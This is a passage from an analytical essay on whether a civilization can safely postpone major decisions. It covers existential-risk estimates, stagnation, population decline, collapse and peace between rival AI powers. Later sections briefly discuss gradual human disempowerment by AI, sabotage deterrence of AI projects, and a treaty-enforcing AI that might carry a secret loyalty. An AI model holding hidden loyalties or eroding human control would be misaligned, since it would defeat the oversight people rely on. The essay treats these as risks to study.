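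The two groups disagree more as the events become more extreme. Their forecasts for a large engineered pandemic differ by a factor of about 2.5, but the yearly extinction risks that Clancy took from the tournament differ by a factor of 140. People can judge the frequency of large pandemics partly from history, but they have no such record for judging how often a terrible pandemic would kill everyone.

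Catastrophes well short of extinction also matter to a civilization that plans to deliberate for a long time. If the forecast rates continued, the chance of at least one catastrophe within 1,000 years would be about 70% by the superforecasters' figures and 94% by the experts'. The institutions in charge of the deliberation would therefore probably have to survive the loss of a tenth of humanity.

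Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after months of argument, neither group had materially changed the other's views. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if participants were looking for support for what they already believed.

There are other reasons not to treat the forecasts as independent measurements. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to do so for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so part of each answer may reflect a general sense of how dangerous the world is. The experts may also have been unusually worried people. Readers of the announcement pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and that about half of the experts dropped out.

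Very small probabilities are hard to express. In a related survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than when asked for a percentage. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, since they had thought more about the subject, but nobody had measured it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later checked 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. This weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters' lower risk estimates, but it doesn't show that the experts' higher ones are right, because faster progress might bring a danger forward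 without making it greater.

### The risk from nuclear war

The existential risk from nuclear war is the probability of a war multiplied by the probability that it would permanently destroy humanity's potential. If the yearly probability of war is 1%, the starting figure in Garwin's example, and 1 war in 1,000 would be an existential catastrophe, the risk is 0.001% a year, which matches Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 a century. The superforecasters' estimate implies almost the same yearly risk, and the experts' estimate implies about seven times as much.

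The probability of war can change quickly. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put it between one in three and one in two. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance that a nuclear war would cause extinction, which implies an extinction risk of at least 1 in 3,000 that year, more than 250 times their strictest upper bound on natural risk. A century's nuclear risk may therefore be concentrated in a few months, in which case an average taken from calm years would miss most of it.

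Estimates of how deadly a nuclear war would be depend largely on how much soot burning cities would send up to block sunlight and ruin harvests. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one group of scientists who estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, and another who expect much less soot. Even under the first estimate, billions would survive. Ord knew of no established way for a war with present arsenals to cause extinction, though he expected the arsenals to grow. If 1 war in 100 would be an existential catastrophe, rather than 1 in 1,000, the hazard would be ten times higher, and past wars don't show which figure is closer.

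### Where the figure of 0.1% comes from

The common assumption of a 0.1% risk each year, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner built into their simulation, goes back to Stern's review of climate economics. Stern needed a rate at which to discount the welfare of future generations, and thought the main good reason to discount it was that those generations might never exist. He assumed a 0.1% chance of this each year, but didn't derive the figure from an analysis of particular dangers.

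It can't describe humanity's past, because at 0.1% a year the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be practically zero. If it is right today, nearly all of the danger is new. It falls between Ord's totals with and without AI, but this is weak support, since his figures are also judgments. The table compares the estimates, and shows what would follow if each rate stayed constant:

| Estimate | Hazard per year | Time until cumulative risk reaches 10% | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
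|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest bound on natural extinction | 0.0001% | 92,000 years | 99.9% |
| Ord's nuclear, environmental and natural risks | 0.003% | 3,300 years | 97% |
| Superforecasters, extinction from all causes | 0.013% | 820 years | 88% |
| Ord's total without AI | 0.08% | 137 years | 46% |
| Experts, extinction from all causes | 0.08% | 133 years | 45% |
| Stern's assumption | 0.1% | 105 years | 37% |
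| Ord's total | 0.18% | 58 years | 16% |

The bottom row is misleading for a civilization that is waiting, because it includes the danger from AI again in every century. The experts' and superforecasters' figures have the same fault, since they also include AI. None of the forecasters said how much of the risk would remain in a world that postponed the most dangerous steps.

The record since 1945 can't show which of these estimates is right. Applying the method of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues to the 81 years since the first nuclear weapons gives an upper bound of about 2.8% a year, far above every figure in the table. Civilization would have had an 85% chance of surviving those years at a risk of 0.2% a year and a 99.8% chance at 0.002%, so its survival is only slight evidence for the lower rate.

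### Waiting without knowing the hazard

Compounding an average hazard understates the chance of surviving a long wait, as an earlier example showed. Suppose now that hazards of 0.2% and 0.002% a year, which roughly span the estimates of human-made risk, are equally likely:

| Length of wait | Survival at the average hazard | Survival with an even chance of 0.2% or 0.002% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 90% | 91% |
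| 1,000 years | 36% | 56% |
| 10,000 years | 0.004% | 41% |

Uncertainty about the annual hazard makes almost no difference to the odds of surviving a century. It improves the odds of surviving 1,000 years, but that is little comfort to anyone planning to deliberate for that long, because if the higher hazard is the true one, they have an 86% chance of perishing before they finish.

A short wait to make a dangerous step safer depends much less on the exact hazard. In the earlier example, the step's risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. The best wait is 23 years if the background hazard is 0.2%, and 69 years if it is 0.002%, so a hundredfold difference in the hazard only triples the wait. Someone who gave each hazard an even chance would wait about 30 years. Whichever hazard turned out to be right, this would lower the chance of survival by less than one percentage point compared with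 the best wait. People can therefore plan a delay of a few decades, but not one of thousands of years, without settling the argument between experts and superforecasters.

### What would narrow the range

Research has already reduced the uncertainty about some of these risks. Astronomers have tracked 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, and so estimate a chance of about 1 in 120,000 that one will hit the Earth in the coming century. For 40 years, climate scientists estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would probably warm the planet by 1.5°C to 4.5°C. They have now narrowed that range to 2.5°C to 4°C. In both cases, researchers studied one measurable part of the danger instead of guessing the probability of extinction directly.

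The same approach could help with nuclear war and pandemics. Better models of fire and soot would show whether a war could starve nearly everyone. Ord hopes that sequencing all the genetic material in samples of waste water or airport air will catch new diseases before anyone has symptoms. Such monitoring would also count how often dangerous pathogens escape or appear, and that count would be much better evidence than a general impression of how many people might want to release one.

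Forecasters could ask about the risk in each year that nobody launches a superintelligent AI. This would separate the risk of waiting from the danger of the launch, which a total for the century combines. Waiting to see whose short-term predictions come true may help less. According to a passage from the tournament's report quoted by one reader, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term questions, so the answers will seldom favour one side.

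Ord assigns a risk of 1 in 30 to dangers nobody has foreseen. That alone comes to 0.034% a year, about ten times his combined figure for nuclear war, environmental damage and natural disasters. It is hard to see what evidence could narrow this estimate.

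## Would a long postponement bring stagnation or decline?

While a civilization postpones its decisions, its technology could stall at a dangerous level, before people have the means to make themselves safe. The civilization could also shrink or collapse and lose the ability to carry out whatever it decided. People could become worse at thinking, even though the delay was meant to help them think better.

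### Stuck at a dangerous level of technology

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that stagnation could hold humanity in an unsustainable state. A world that had stopped at the technology of the 1920s would have kept burning fossil fuels, with no good substitute, until they ran out or ruined the climate. Stopping today would leave people with nuclear weapons, a growing ability to engineer pathogens, and no reliable defences against either.

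MacAskill doesn't expect stagnation to last forever. In his notes to the book, he reasons that a stagnant world would lack AI that can do research, so no regime could use it to make its values permanent. Cultures would keep changing, and eventually one of them would restart growth. But this might take thousands of years, and the risk from those years would add to the dangers of later technology, which people would still have to face. Suppose those later dangers leave an 80% chance of survival. If people first spent 1,000 stagnant years at a risk of 0.1% a year, their overall chance of survival would be 29%. At McAleese's 0.003% a year, it would be 78%, so the level at which technology stalls matters as much as the length of the stagnation.

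### Why progress might slow

According to Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), MacAskill's two main reasons to expect stagnation are that innovation becomes harder as it goes on and that people have fewer children as their countries grow richer.

The best-known evidence that innovation is becoming harder comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They treat economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the average researcher's productivity. They measure the output of American research by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that doesn't come from using more labour or machinery. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers. Since the 1930s, the number of researchers has risen 23-fold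 by this measure, while the growth they produce has fallen by almost half. The average researcher's productivity has therefore fallen 41-fold, halving about every 13 years.

Research has also become less productive in particular fields. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of new drugs per unit of research fell by 3.5% a year between 1970 and 2015, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes medicine will remove the danger from pandemics.

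One model that fits these findings is

growth rate of technology = αS / A^β

where A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers, α is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. For the American economy, β is roughly 3, so each doubling of technology takes eight times as much research as the one before. MacAskill uses a more cautious value of 2, which makes it four times as much. If technology is growing by 1.5% a year and the number of researchers then stays constant, the next doubling takes 100 years, the following one 400, and the one after that 1,600.

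With a constant number of researchers and a β of 2, technology grows roughly as the square root of time, which may be too slow for safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, catastrophe is certain even if technology grows as the fourth power of time. If the two models measure technology in comparable ways, a civilization can reach lasting safety through growth only if its research effort keeps increasing.

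Some readers doubt that these findings are so worrying. A short comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the use of a constant percentage increase as the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title. They also mention other possible causes, such as cuts in basic research or firms doing research mainly to defend their market position. Governments might be able to reverse some of these. *Draft for comment*, an essay on an online forum, points out that stagnation doesn't follow merely because ideas are getting harder to find. Growth continued for decades while research effort rose to compensate.

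Research effort can't rise forever if the population doesn't. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* includes an estimate that about 1.7 percentage points of America's 2% annual growth since the 1950s came from temporary changes, such as a rise in the share of workers doing research, which can't exceed 100%. The same page quotes Jones on the many talented people whom poverty in China and India, or barriers against women, have kept out of research. Bringing them in could sustain progress for some time, though presumably not for thousands of years.

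### A shrinking population

World population may soon start to fall. MacAskill relies on a 2020 projection that it will very likely peak just after the middle of this century and decline substantially by 2100. The United Nations expected growth to last longer, but in 2024 it also projected a peak before 2100. In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue that there is no reason to expect the decline to stop by itself.

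Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, works out what this would do to technology. If the population shrinks at a constant rate η, the flow of new ideas dries up and technology approaches a ceiling. In the simplest case, the ceiling is

A* = A₀ × (1 + βg/η)^(1/β)

where A₀ is today's level and g is today's growth rate. If g and η are both 1% a year and β is 3, technology never rises more than 59% above its present level. Jones gives a range of 60% to 90% for income per person, depending on how much is lost when many researchers work at once. Meanwhile, a population of ten billion would fall to about 450,000 in 1,000 years. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet. He doesn't model existential risk, but in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation a ceiling on technology makes catastrophe certain.

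Putting off a response can change what the best response is. In Jones's model, a planner who acts early chooses higher birth rates, because more people discover more ideas, and both population and living standards then grow indefinitely. But if nobody acts until technological growth has slowed to less than 0.1% a year, even the best policy ends in an Empty Planet. By then there is so much knowledge per person that a few more people's ideas add too little to justify raising them. If technology is growing by 1% a year, the population is shrinking by 0.5% a year and β is 3, technological growth falls to 0.1% in about 165 years.

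That threshold comes from one set of assumptions, so the date is only a rough guide. The trap also depends on what the planner values. People who gave more weight to distant generations might still choose to have more children. Jones says that his results are not a forecast and that groups with high birth rates could eventually dominate the population.

Jones also assumes that knowledge is never lost. If knowledge decayed at a constant rate, living standards would fall as the population did. He cites the economist Michael Kremer on Tasmania, where technology declined over thousands of years, and on nearby Flinders Island, where the small population died out. Kremer thought such losses mattered little for the world as a whole, but a world of 450,000 people might be more like Tasmania than like our world.

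### If machines can do the research

The researchers in the equation could be AIs, and Jones accepts that AI might keep living standards rising while the population falls. If the number of AI researchers grew by 30% a year and β were 3, technology would eventually grow by 10% a year.

When MacAskill wrote his book, he thought such AI was far from certain to arrive this century. He cited one estimate that gave it about a 20% chance by 2100 and another that gave it 60% to 90%. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. In April 2026, the Metaculus forecast for its arrival was 2032. If the later forecasts are even roughly right, a shortage of researchers is unlikely to end progress, although laboratory experiments and clinical trials would still take time.

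A civilization that postpones advanced AI chooses to give up this remedy. Over a few decades the loss is probably tolerable, because human researchers can continue with help from less capable systems. Over several centuries, the falling population could become a serious problem again. The strongest reason to wait for safer AI therefore supports a delay long enough to do the safety research, but it weakens if that research slows for lack of people.

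A chosen halt still has advantages over involuntary stagnation, which people can't end by voting. People who choose to stop can exempt vaccines, wait for a safer moment to begin the halt, and resume when they have a reason to, though Hanson fears they may come to prefer stasis. But a chosen halt may become involuntary. If a generation of scientists retires without training successors, those who want to restart the research may first have to rediscover how to do it.

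### Collapse and a second attempt

Forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament imply that a civilization that waits 1,000 years will probably suffer at least one disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. Losing a tenth of the population need not cause a collapse, and MacAskill is fairly optimistic about larger shocks. He finds it hard to see how even extreme global warming could lead directly to the collapse of civilization, since richer countries and temperate regions could adapt (quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, 2022).

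MacAskill also thinks that survivors of a collapse would probably rebuild an industrial society, but worries that they might lack easily accessible fossil fuels. Steel and cement works use coal for high-temperature heat. Hydrogen and ammonia could replace it, but in his notes he describes their progress as uncertain even with the support of modern industry. Survivors would need steel and cement long before they could build that industry.

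Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, objects that most discussions of recovery stop too early, because a rebuilt civilization that can destroy itself still has to get through the dangerous period. If the yearly risk of collapse is r and the period lasts N years, the chance of getting through is (1 − r)ᴺ. Arepo dates the start of the present period to 1945 and considers lengths from 120 to 360 years. A second attempt would take longer, because the first civilization would have used up the best fuels and scattered much of its metal.

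The table uses Arepo's middle length of 155 years. Most of the figures are Arepo's, and the column for a second attempt at the same speed uses the same formula with no shortage of resources.

| Yearly risk of collapse | First attempt, from now | Second attempt, same speed | 1.4 times as slow | 4 times as slow | 16 times as slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 86% | 80% | 54% | 8% |
| 0.3% | 80% | 63% | 52% | 16% | 0.06% |
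| 1.6% | 30% | 8% | 3% | 0.005% | practically zero |

Survivors of a collapse could keep trying until they succeeded if they always recovered and every attempt were as fast as the first. But scarcity would make later attempts slower. If the yearly risk were 0.3% and each attempt took four times as long as the last, all the attempts after a first collapse would have a combined chance of success of only about 16%. By this reasoning, the collapse would destroy four fifths of humanity's chance of a long future, even though nobody at the time would call it an existential catastrophe.

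The answer depends on how much slower the next attempt would be, which Arepo admits is extremely hard to estimate even to within a factor of ten. Luisa Rodriguez and Carl Shulman suggest that survivors might have an easier time than we did, because they could salvage what we left behind. Arepo replies that much of the refined metal would corrode within perhaps 500 years, so it would help only those who rebuilt quickly. But survivors might also inherit books, and they would at least know that vaccines and electric motors were possible. The formula also assumes that slow development carries the same risk per year as fast development, which may be too pessimistic if institutions would have more time to adapt.

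A collapse would also be evidence that civilization is fragile. In an example from MacAskill's notes, someone is 90% sure that the chance of collapse in a century is about 1%, but thinks there is a 10% probability that it is 40%. Their overall estimate is about 5%. If civilization collapses and then recovers, they should raise that estimate to about 33%. MacAskill adds that a more realistic starting point would give a smaller increase.

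Arepo concludes that faster technological progress could be desirable even if it adds some risk of catastrophe, because it shortens the period in which civilization uses up resources. A civilization that intends to wait could take the less risky precaution of leaving coal in the ground and storing metals and technical manuals where survivors could find them. These precautions would not preserve the deliberation. MacAskill notes that a civilization that recovered would have very different values from today's, so its people might have no interest in the decision their ancestors postponed.

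### Thinking in a world without growth

Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, argues that a society could survive its long reflection and still reach bad conclusions. Hunters who misunderstand their surroundings go hungry, and firms that misjudge their customers lose money. People who reason well about the physical world therefore do better, and Larks thinks the habits they learn carry over to moral questions. In a static society, ideas would instead spread because they were enjoyable to believe or useful for attacking rivals.

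Larks also expects politics to become a struggle over fixed resources. If incomes grow by 2% a year, they rise by 81% over 30 years, and nearly everyone can expect to do better. Without growth, one person can usually gain only if another loses, so people would have more reason to compete for political power and would use moral arguments to win it. If everyone began the reflection already knowing which conclusion they needed, it would be worse than no reflection at all.

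The historical evidence is thin. Larks mentions Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who restricted contact with foreigners from the 1630s to the 1850s, and knows of no great advance that came from this seclusion. Japan did have some notable achievements in this period. Osaka merchants traded rice futures in the eighteenth century, and in 1804 the surgeon Hanaoka Seishū operated under general anaesthesia, about four decades before surgeons in America did. But Japan fell well behind in industry and weapons, and in 1853 it could not turn away the American warships that came to demand trade. If the whole world stood still, there would be no outsiders to threaten it or to learn from.

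Larks's other example is that universities are more prone to political fashions than businesses, because academics depend on the approval of their peers while businesses have to make a profit. Even if that is true, profit tests whether people understand markets, and many moral mistakes are profitable. Aristotle's Greece was full of trade and war, and its citizens kept slaves throughout. Larks anticipates this objection and relies mainly on the claim about habits of thought. That claim is plausible, but a society with good scientists and engineers would satisfy it.

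MacAskill hopes that migration would help to show which societies are better to live in. Larks replies that a pleasant society with few children might depend on migrants from a less pleasant one with many, so not every society could copy it. MacAskill has also suggested limiting how populous a country may become, to prevent any one culture from dominating the rest. If those limits forced the most attractive countries to close their borders, migration would be a much weaker sign of where people wanted to live.

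In a comment on Larks's essay, Gloor is less sure that competition helps. Without it, he suggests, people might think more carefully because they would have less need to impress others. They might also adopt extreme values that they could never live by in ordinary circumstances. Many people become committed altruists because they see urgent suffering, he adds, so those who grew up after the worst problems were gone might care about different things. He considers this neither good nor bad in itself.

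Gloor also warns that the order in which people hear arguments can affect their conclusions, and that an AI adviser may influence them even when its designers want it to be neutral. He is writing mainly about one person reflecting under ideal conditions. A society could guard against some of these distortions by letting separate groups reflect with different advisers and then comparing their conclusions. But Gloor points out that designing such an arrangement already requires judgments about what counts as good reflection.

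Larks acknowledges that the long reflection may not forbid growth, and says the essay deliberately tests a harsh interpretation of it. MacAskill's description includes far more advanced technology and a better understanding of the world, so science would continue. A ban on settling other star systems also would not restrict the economy until far in the future. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would take about 1,500 years to reach the sun's total output.

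Growth at that rate could not last for 10,000 years in any case. Energy use would have to increase by a factor of about 10⁸⁶, vastly more than all the reachable galaxies could supply. Larks would prefer people to settle space while they reflect, but this would only postpone the need for very slow growth. Any civilization that lasts long enough will therefore have to learn to conduct politics without rapid growth, whether or not it holds a long reflection.

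### Which delays carry these dangers

Postponing a single dangerous technology for a few decades carries little risk of stagnation or decline. Other research continues, people still compete and trade, and the population changes too slowly to matter much. The risk is greater if the technology is advanced AI and the delay lasts centuries, since AI may be the best substitute for a shrinking number of researchers. Halting all technology would be worse, because people would remain exposed to existing dangers while using up fuel and losing skills, and they would have the stagnant politics that Larks describes.

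A reflection that rules out only a short list of irreversible acts avoids most of this, but it can't leave society to run itself. If MacAskill's population of ten billion shrank by 0.1% a year, about 450,000 people would be left after 10,000 years, and if it grew by 0.1% a year, there would be more than 200 trillion. A birth rate only about 3% below replacement level would be enough to cause that decline, so people would have to adjust their numbers repeatedly throughout the reflection. How many people should exist is among the hardest questions they would be trying to answer, but they would have to act on some answer from the start.

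## Can rival powers with advanced AI stay at peace through a long deliberation?

A civilization without a single authority can finish a long deliberation only if its rival powers avoid catastrophe until the end. Suppose ten powers could each destroy civilization, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of doing so in any year. The chance that none of them does is 37% after a century and about 1 in 22,000 after 1,000 years. For civilization to have a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 years, each power's yearly chance of destroying it could be no higher than about 1 in 95,000.

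This calculation treats the powers as acting alone, but wars start between powers, and ten powers form 45 pairs. If each pair had a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophic war, the chance of surviving a century would be only 1%. With two powers, which form one pair, it would be 90%. But most pairs have little to fight about, and powers can restrain one another. If the others could stop 99% of the catastrophes that any of the ten began, the chance of surviving 1,000 years would rise to 90%. The number of powers therefore matters less than their reasons for fighting and how strongly they are restrained.

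### Why rivals fight when peace would pay better

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should nearly always be some peaceful division that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rivals sometimes fail to reach one. They may hide their strength or resolve in order to bargain harder. They may also not trust each other to keep a bargain once power has shifted. Robert Powell examined this second problem further in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

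Suppose two equally strong powers dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by going to war. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each side more than 40. Now suppose one of them is about to make an advance that will give it a 90% chance of winning. Afterwards it will refuse any deal worth less than 80, which leaves its rival at most 20. The rival does better to attack now, while it can still expect 40. The rising power might sincerely promise to leave its rival 45, and both would prefer that to war now, but nothing will force the rising power to keep its promise once it is stronger.

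In this example, war follows if the shift in the chance of winning is larger than the total cost of war as a share of the prize. The shift is 40 percentage points and the cost is 20%. If the advance raised the chance of winning only to 60%, or if a war cost each side 30, a deal would be possible. The rising power can also compensate its rival in advance, so war requires the shift to come faster than the rising power can pay.

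Advanced AI could make preventive war more likely in two ways. A lead of a few months in AI research might turn into a decisive military lead, a very large and sudden shift in power. AI might also make a preventive attack less destructive, since a cyberattack on a rival's computers need not kill anyone. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, made war so destructive that hardly any shift in power would be worth fighting over.

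Power is bound to shift during a long deliberation. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 3% a year and the other by 2%, the first will be 2.7 times as large after a century. Rivals can usually adapt to a shift this slow by renegotiating as they go, much as Britain made concessions to the United States around 1900. But to stay at peace through a deliberation of 1,000 years, they also have to get through every sudden shift that new technology brings.

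### The advantage of moving first

A power that would rather have peace may still attack if it expects its rival to attack first. Suppose peace is worth 50 to each side, striking first is worth 40, and being struck first is worth nothing. Either side should then strike if it sees more than a 20% chance of an imminent attack. If better defences reduced the value of a first strike to 10, the threshold would be 80%. In a crisis, one side's fear gives the other a reason to fear an attack, so a threshold of 20% is much easier to reach.

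Nobody knows whether advanced AI will favour attack or defence. It can help programmers fix weaknesses in their software, but it can also help intruders find the ones that remain. The balance may differ between computer networks and engineered diseases, and could change many times in 1,000 years. A peace that depends on strong defences would have to last through any periods when attackers had the advantage.

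Settling space also rewards whoever moves first, which is why Stocker doubted that an agreement to wait would hold. If all ships travel at the same speed, a group with a ten-year head start reaches every star ten years before anyone else. A head start matters much less while ships are still improving. If a ship leaves ten years early at half the speed of light, a ship travelling at 99% of the speed of light will overtake it after about ten light years, when it has passed only about a dozen stars. If the first ship travels at 98%, it keeps its lead for nearly 1,000 light years. The temptation to cheat would therefore grow as engineers approached the limits of what is possible, perhaps late in the deliberation. This assumes that a group can hold what it reaches first.

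### Losing control without a war

Rivals could stay at peace for centuries and still lose the ability to carry out whatever they decided. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that even incremental progress in AI could cause an existential catastrophe by eroding human influence over the economy, culture and the state. These systems have served people fairly well partly because they depended on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A company or government that replaces people with better and cheaper machines gains on its rivals, so the others have to do the same. People could lose their influence this way even if no machine were hostile and nobody wanted the result.

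*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. So a world that agreed to halt AI development while it deliberated would be in less danger, although companies would keep finding uses for the systems they already had. But competition makes such an agreement hard to keep. Kulveit and colleagues themselves call for international coordination, regulation and much new research.

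The philosopher Joe Carlsmith warns that some groups might value growth for its own sake, a problem that would remain even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. He calls these groups locusts, because they consume resources as fast as they can in order to spread. Rivals in an arms race have a common reason to agree to stop, since all of them would be better off. Locusts have no reason to agree to slow down, and a group that spends part of its wealth on art, leisure or moral philosophy may fall behind them.

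Suppose such a group begins with 1% of the world's resources and grows by 2.1% a year, while everyone else grows by 2%. After a century, it has only 1.1% of the total. It has half after about 4,700 years, and more than 99% after 10,000. If its advantage were a full percentage point, it would reach half in about 470 years. Competition of this kind matters little during a pause of a few decades, but in a 10,000-year reflection it could decide the outcome before the deliberation ends.

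The calculation assumes that the advantage persists and that nobody interferes. Other groups could tax the locusts or forbid them to expand, but Carlsmith worries that the control this requires might itself be frightening. He also thinks a world dominated by locusts might be less empty than it sounds, because they would need intelligence and advanced technology to spread, and consciousness may come with intelligence.

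### Deterrence by sabotage

Nuclear powers avoid attacking one another partly because they expect retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts a similar standoff over AI, which it calls mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If a state's rival is close to building superintelligence, the state is in danger whether the rival controls the system or loses control of it. The state therefore has good reason to disable the project before it succeeds, by sabotage, cyberattack or bombing. If every state expects this, none can gain by trying to build superintelligence.

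This scheme is attractive mainly because it requires no trust. Each state acts to protect itself, and the largest computing centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. If the scheme worked, it would also prevent the sudden shifts in power that make bargains between rivals fragile. It assumes that states can see how far a rival's AI has progressed and reach its computers, and that a government will accept the loss of its most valuable project without starting a war.

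*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions the last of these assumptions, arguing that the threat of sabotage is also a threat of military escalation. It adds that if AI projects became highly resistant to sabotage and cyberattack, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, a dangerously unstable situation.

MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A government with nuclear submarines can wait out a warning that may be false, because it could still retaliate after a real attack. Under MAIM, a government that waits until it is certain may be too late, so it has to act on doubtful evidence. Its target may then respond by hiding the next project better. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued a larger weapons programme in secret.

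Even effective sabotage may not be enough to protect a very long deliberation. Suppose a secret project takes five years to succeed, and rivals have a 50% chance each year of finding and disabling it. About 3% of such projects would succeed. If some state started one every 20 years, the chance that all of them failed over 1,000 years would be about 20%. Repeated failures might discourage further attempts, but better hardware would make each project smaller and easier to hide. MAIM therefore seems better suited to a delay of a few decades than many centuries.

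### Inspection, treaties and trade

AI might make treaties easier to trust. Governments usually resist thorough inspections because an inspector who sees enough to detect cheating also sees secrets worth stealing. An AI inspector could examine everything, report only whether its host was keeping to the treaty, and erase the rest. Rivals could go further and jointly build a system to enforce their agreement, using the same methods that might make an institution permanent. If neither side could override the system, the rising power in the earlier example could make a promise of 45 that its rival would believe.

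An AI system that enforces a treaty may be the best hope for lasting peace between rivals, because it would remove a cause of war, whereas deterrence only increases what each side would lose in one. But each side would have to be sure that the other had not given the system a secret loyalty, and that the system would do what the treaty intended. People would also have to solve these problems before the sudden shift in power arrived, and rivals may need such a system most while they are still unable to build it.

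Some treaties need no enforcer because each party would lose more from the treaty's collapse than it could gain by cheating. If a treaty is worth 1 a year to each party, and they discount the future at 5% a year, its future is worth about 20 to each of them, so none would destroy it for a gain of 10. This incentive is enough for many ordinary agreements, but it fails if a single act of cheating could bring permanent dominance, because the cheater would no longer have to fear punishment.

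Trade gives rivals a further reason to keep the peace. Two powers racing to settle the same 20 billion galaxies might each have an even chance of taking them all. They could instead agree to take half each and save the resources they would have used in the race. Most people would prefer the certain half, since ten billion galaxies are probably nearly as good as twenty. Rivals with different tastes could do even better if each gave up what it values less in exchange for what it values more. But trade can't reconcile people whose aims conflict directly, for instance if one side wants to prevent suffering that the other intends to cause.

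Large gains from peace do not guarantee it. Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that conquest no longer paid for countries whose economies depended on one another. The First World War still broke out four years later, and it did much to support his argument.

### What the nuclear era can show

Nuclear weapons provide the closest test of whether rivals can live for long with the power to destroy one another. Nobody has used one in war for 81 years, although the number of nuclear powers has grown from one to nine. The table shows how likely such a record would be if the yearly chance of nuclear war were constant, and what that chance would mean for the next 1,000 years:

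| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of 1,000 more years without one |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | practically zero |
| 1% | 44% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

The years without nuclear war since 1945 are almost as weak a guide to the risk of nuclear war as to the risk of extinction. Such a period is only about twice as likely if the annual risk of nuclear war is 0.1% as if it is 1%, but the prospects for a 1,000-year deliberation are completely different at those two rates. Laplace's rule of succession gives a 45% chance of another century without nuclear war and a less than 8% chance of another 1,000 years without one.

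Near misses add some evidence, but people disagree about how to interpret it. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. This could mean that people in such positions are careful, or that the world was lucky in who was on duty. If there had been ten such incidents, each with a 5% chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten would still have been about 60%.

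The era offers some evidence that governments don't always act as the theory of shifting power predicts. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and its leaders knew this would not last. Some Americans, including the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but the government never launched one. Its leaders may have found the idea monstrous. They also had few bombs at first and could not have counted on a quick victory.

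It's also hard to tell how much of the peace was due to deterrence. Alliances, memories of the Second World War and a growing taboo against using nuclear weapons may all have helped. AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that it is improving quickly, has many commercial uses, and might allow the leading power to disarm its rivals. No nuclear power could be confident of doing that once its main rivals had missiles on submarines. The nuclear era is therefore better evidence that leaders avoid wars they expect to be ruinous than that they would accept a rival's sudden lead in AI.

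### The attempts of 2026 to agree on a slower pace

Events in autumn 2026 gave some idea of what rivals would accept. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for slower improvement of the most capable systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each AI company, then agreeing on limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, though Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that his promise did not amount to endorsing the whole plan.

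In the earlier model, preparation cuts a 20% risk by a tenth each year, so two extra years would lower it only to about 16%. Amodei expects the extra time to help more than that, because researchers can learn far more from present systems than from those of 2023.

The two most important governments were unenthusiastic. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. The suspicion had some basis. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips out of China so that China doesn't overtake the United States during a slowdown. A measure that makes one side feel safe enough to slow down can easily look to the other like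 a planned shift in power.

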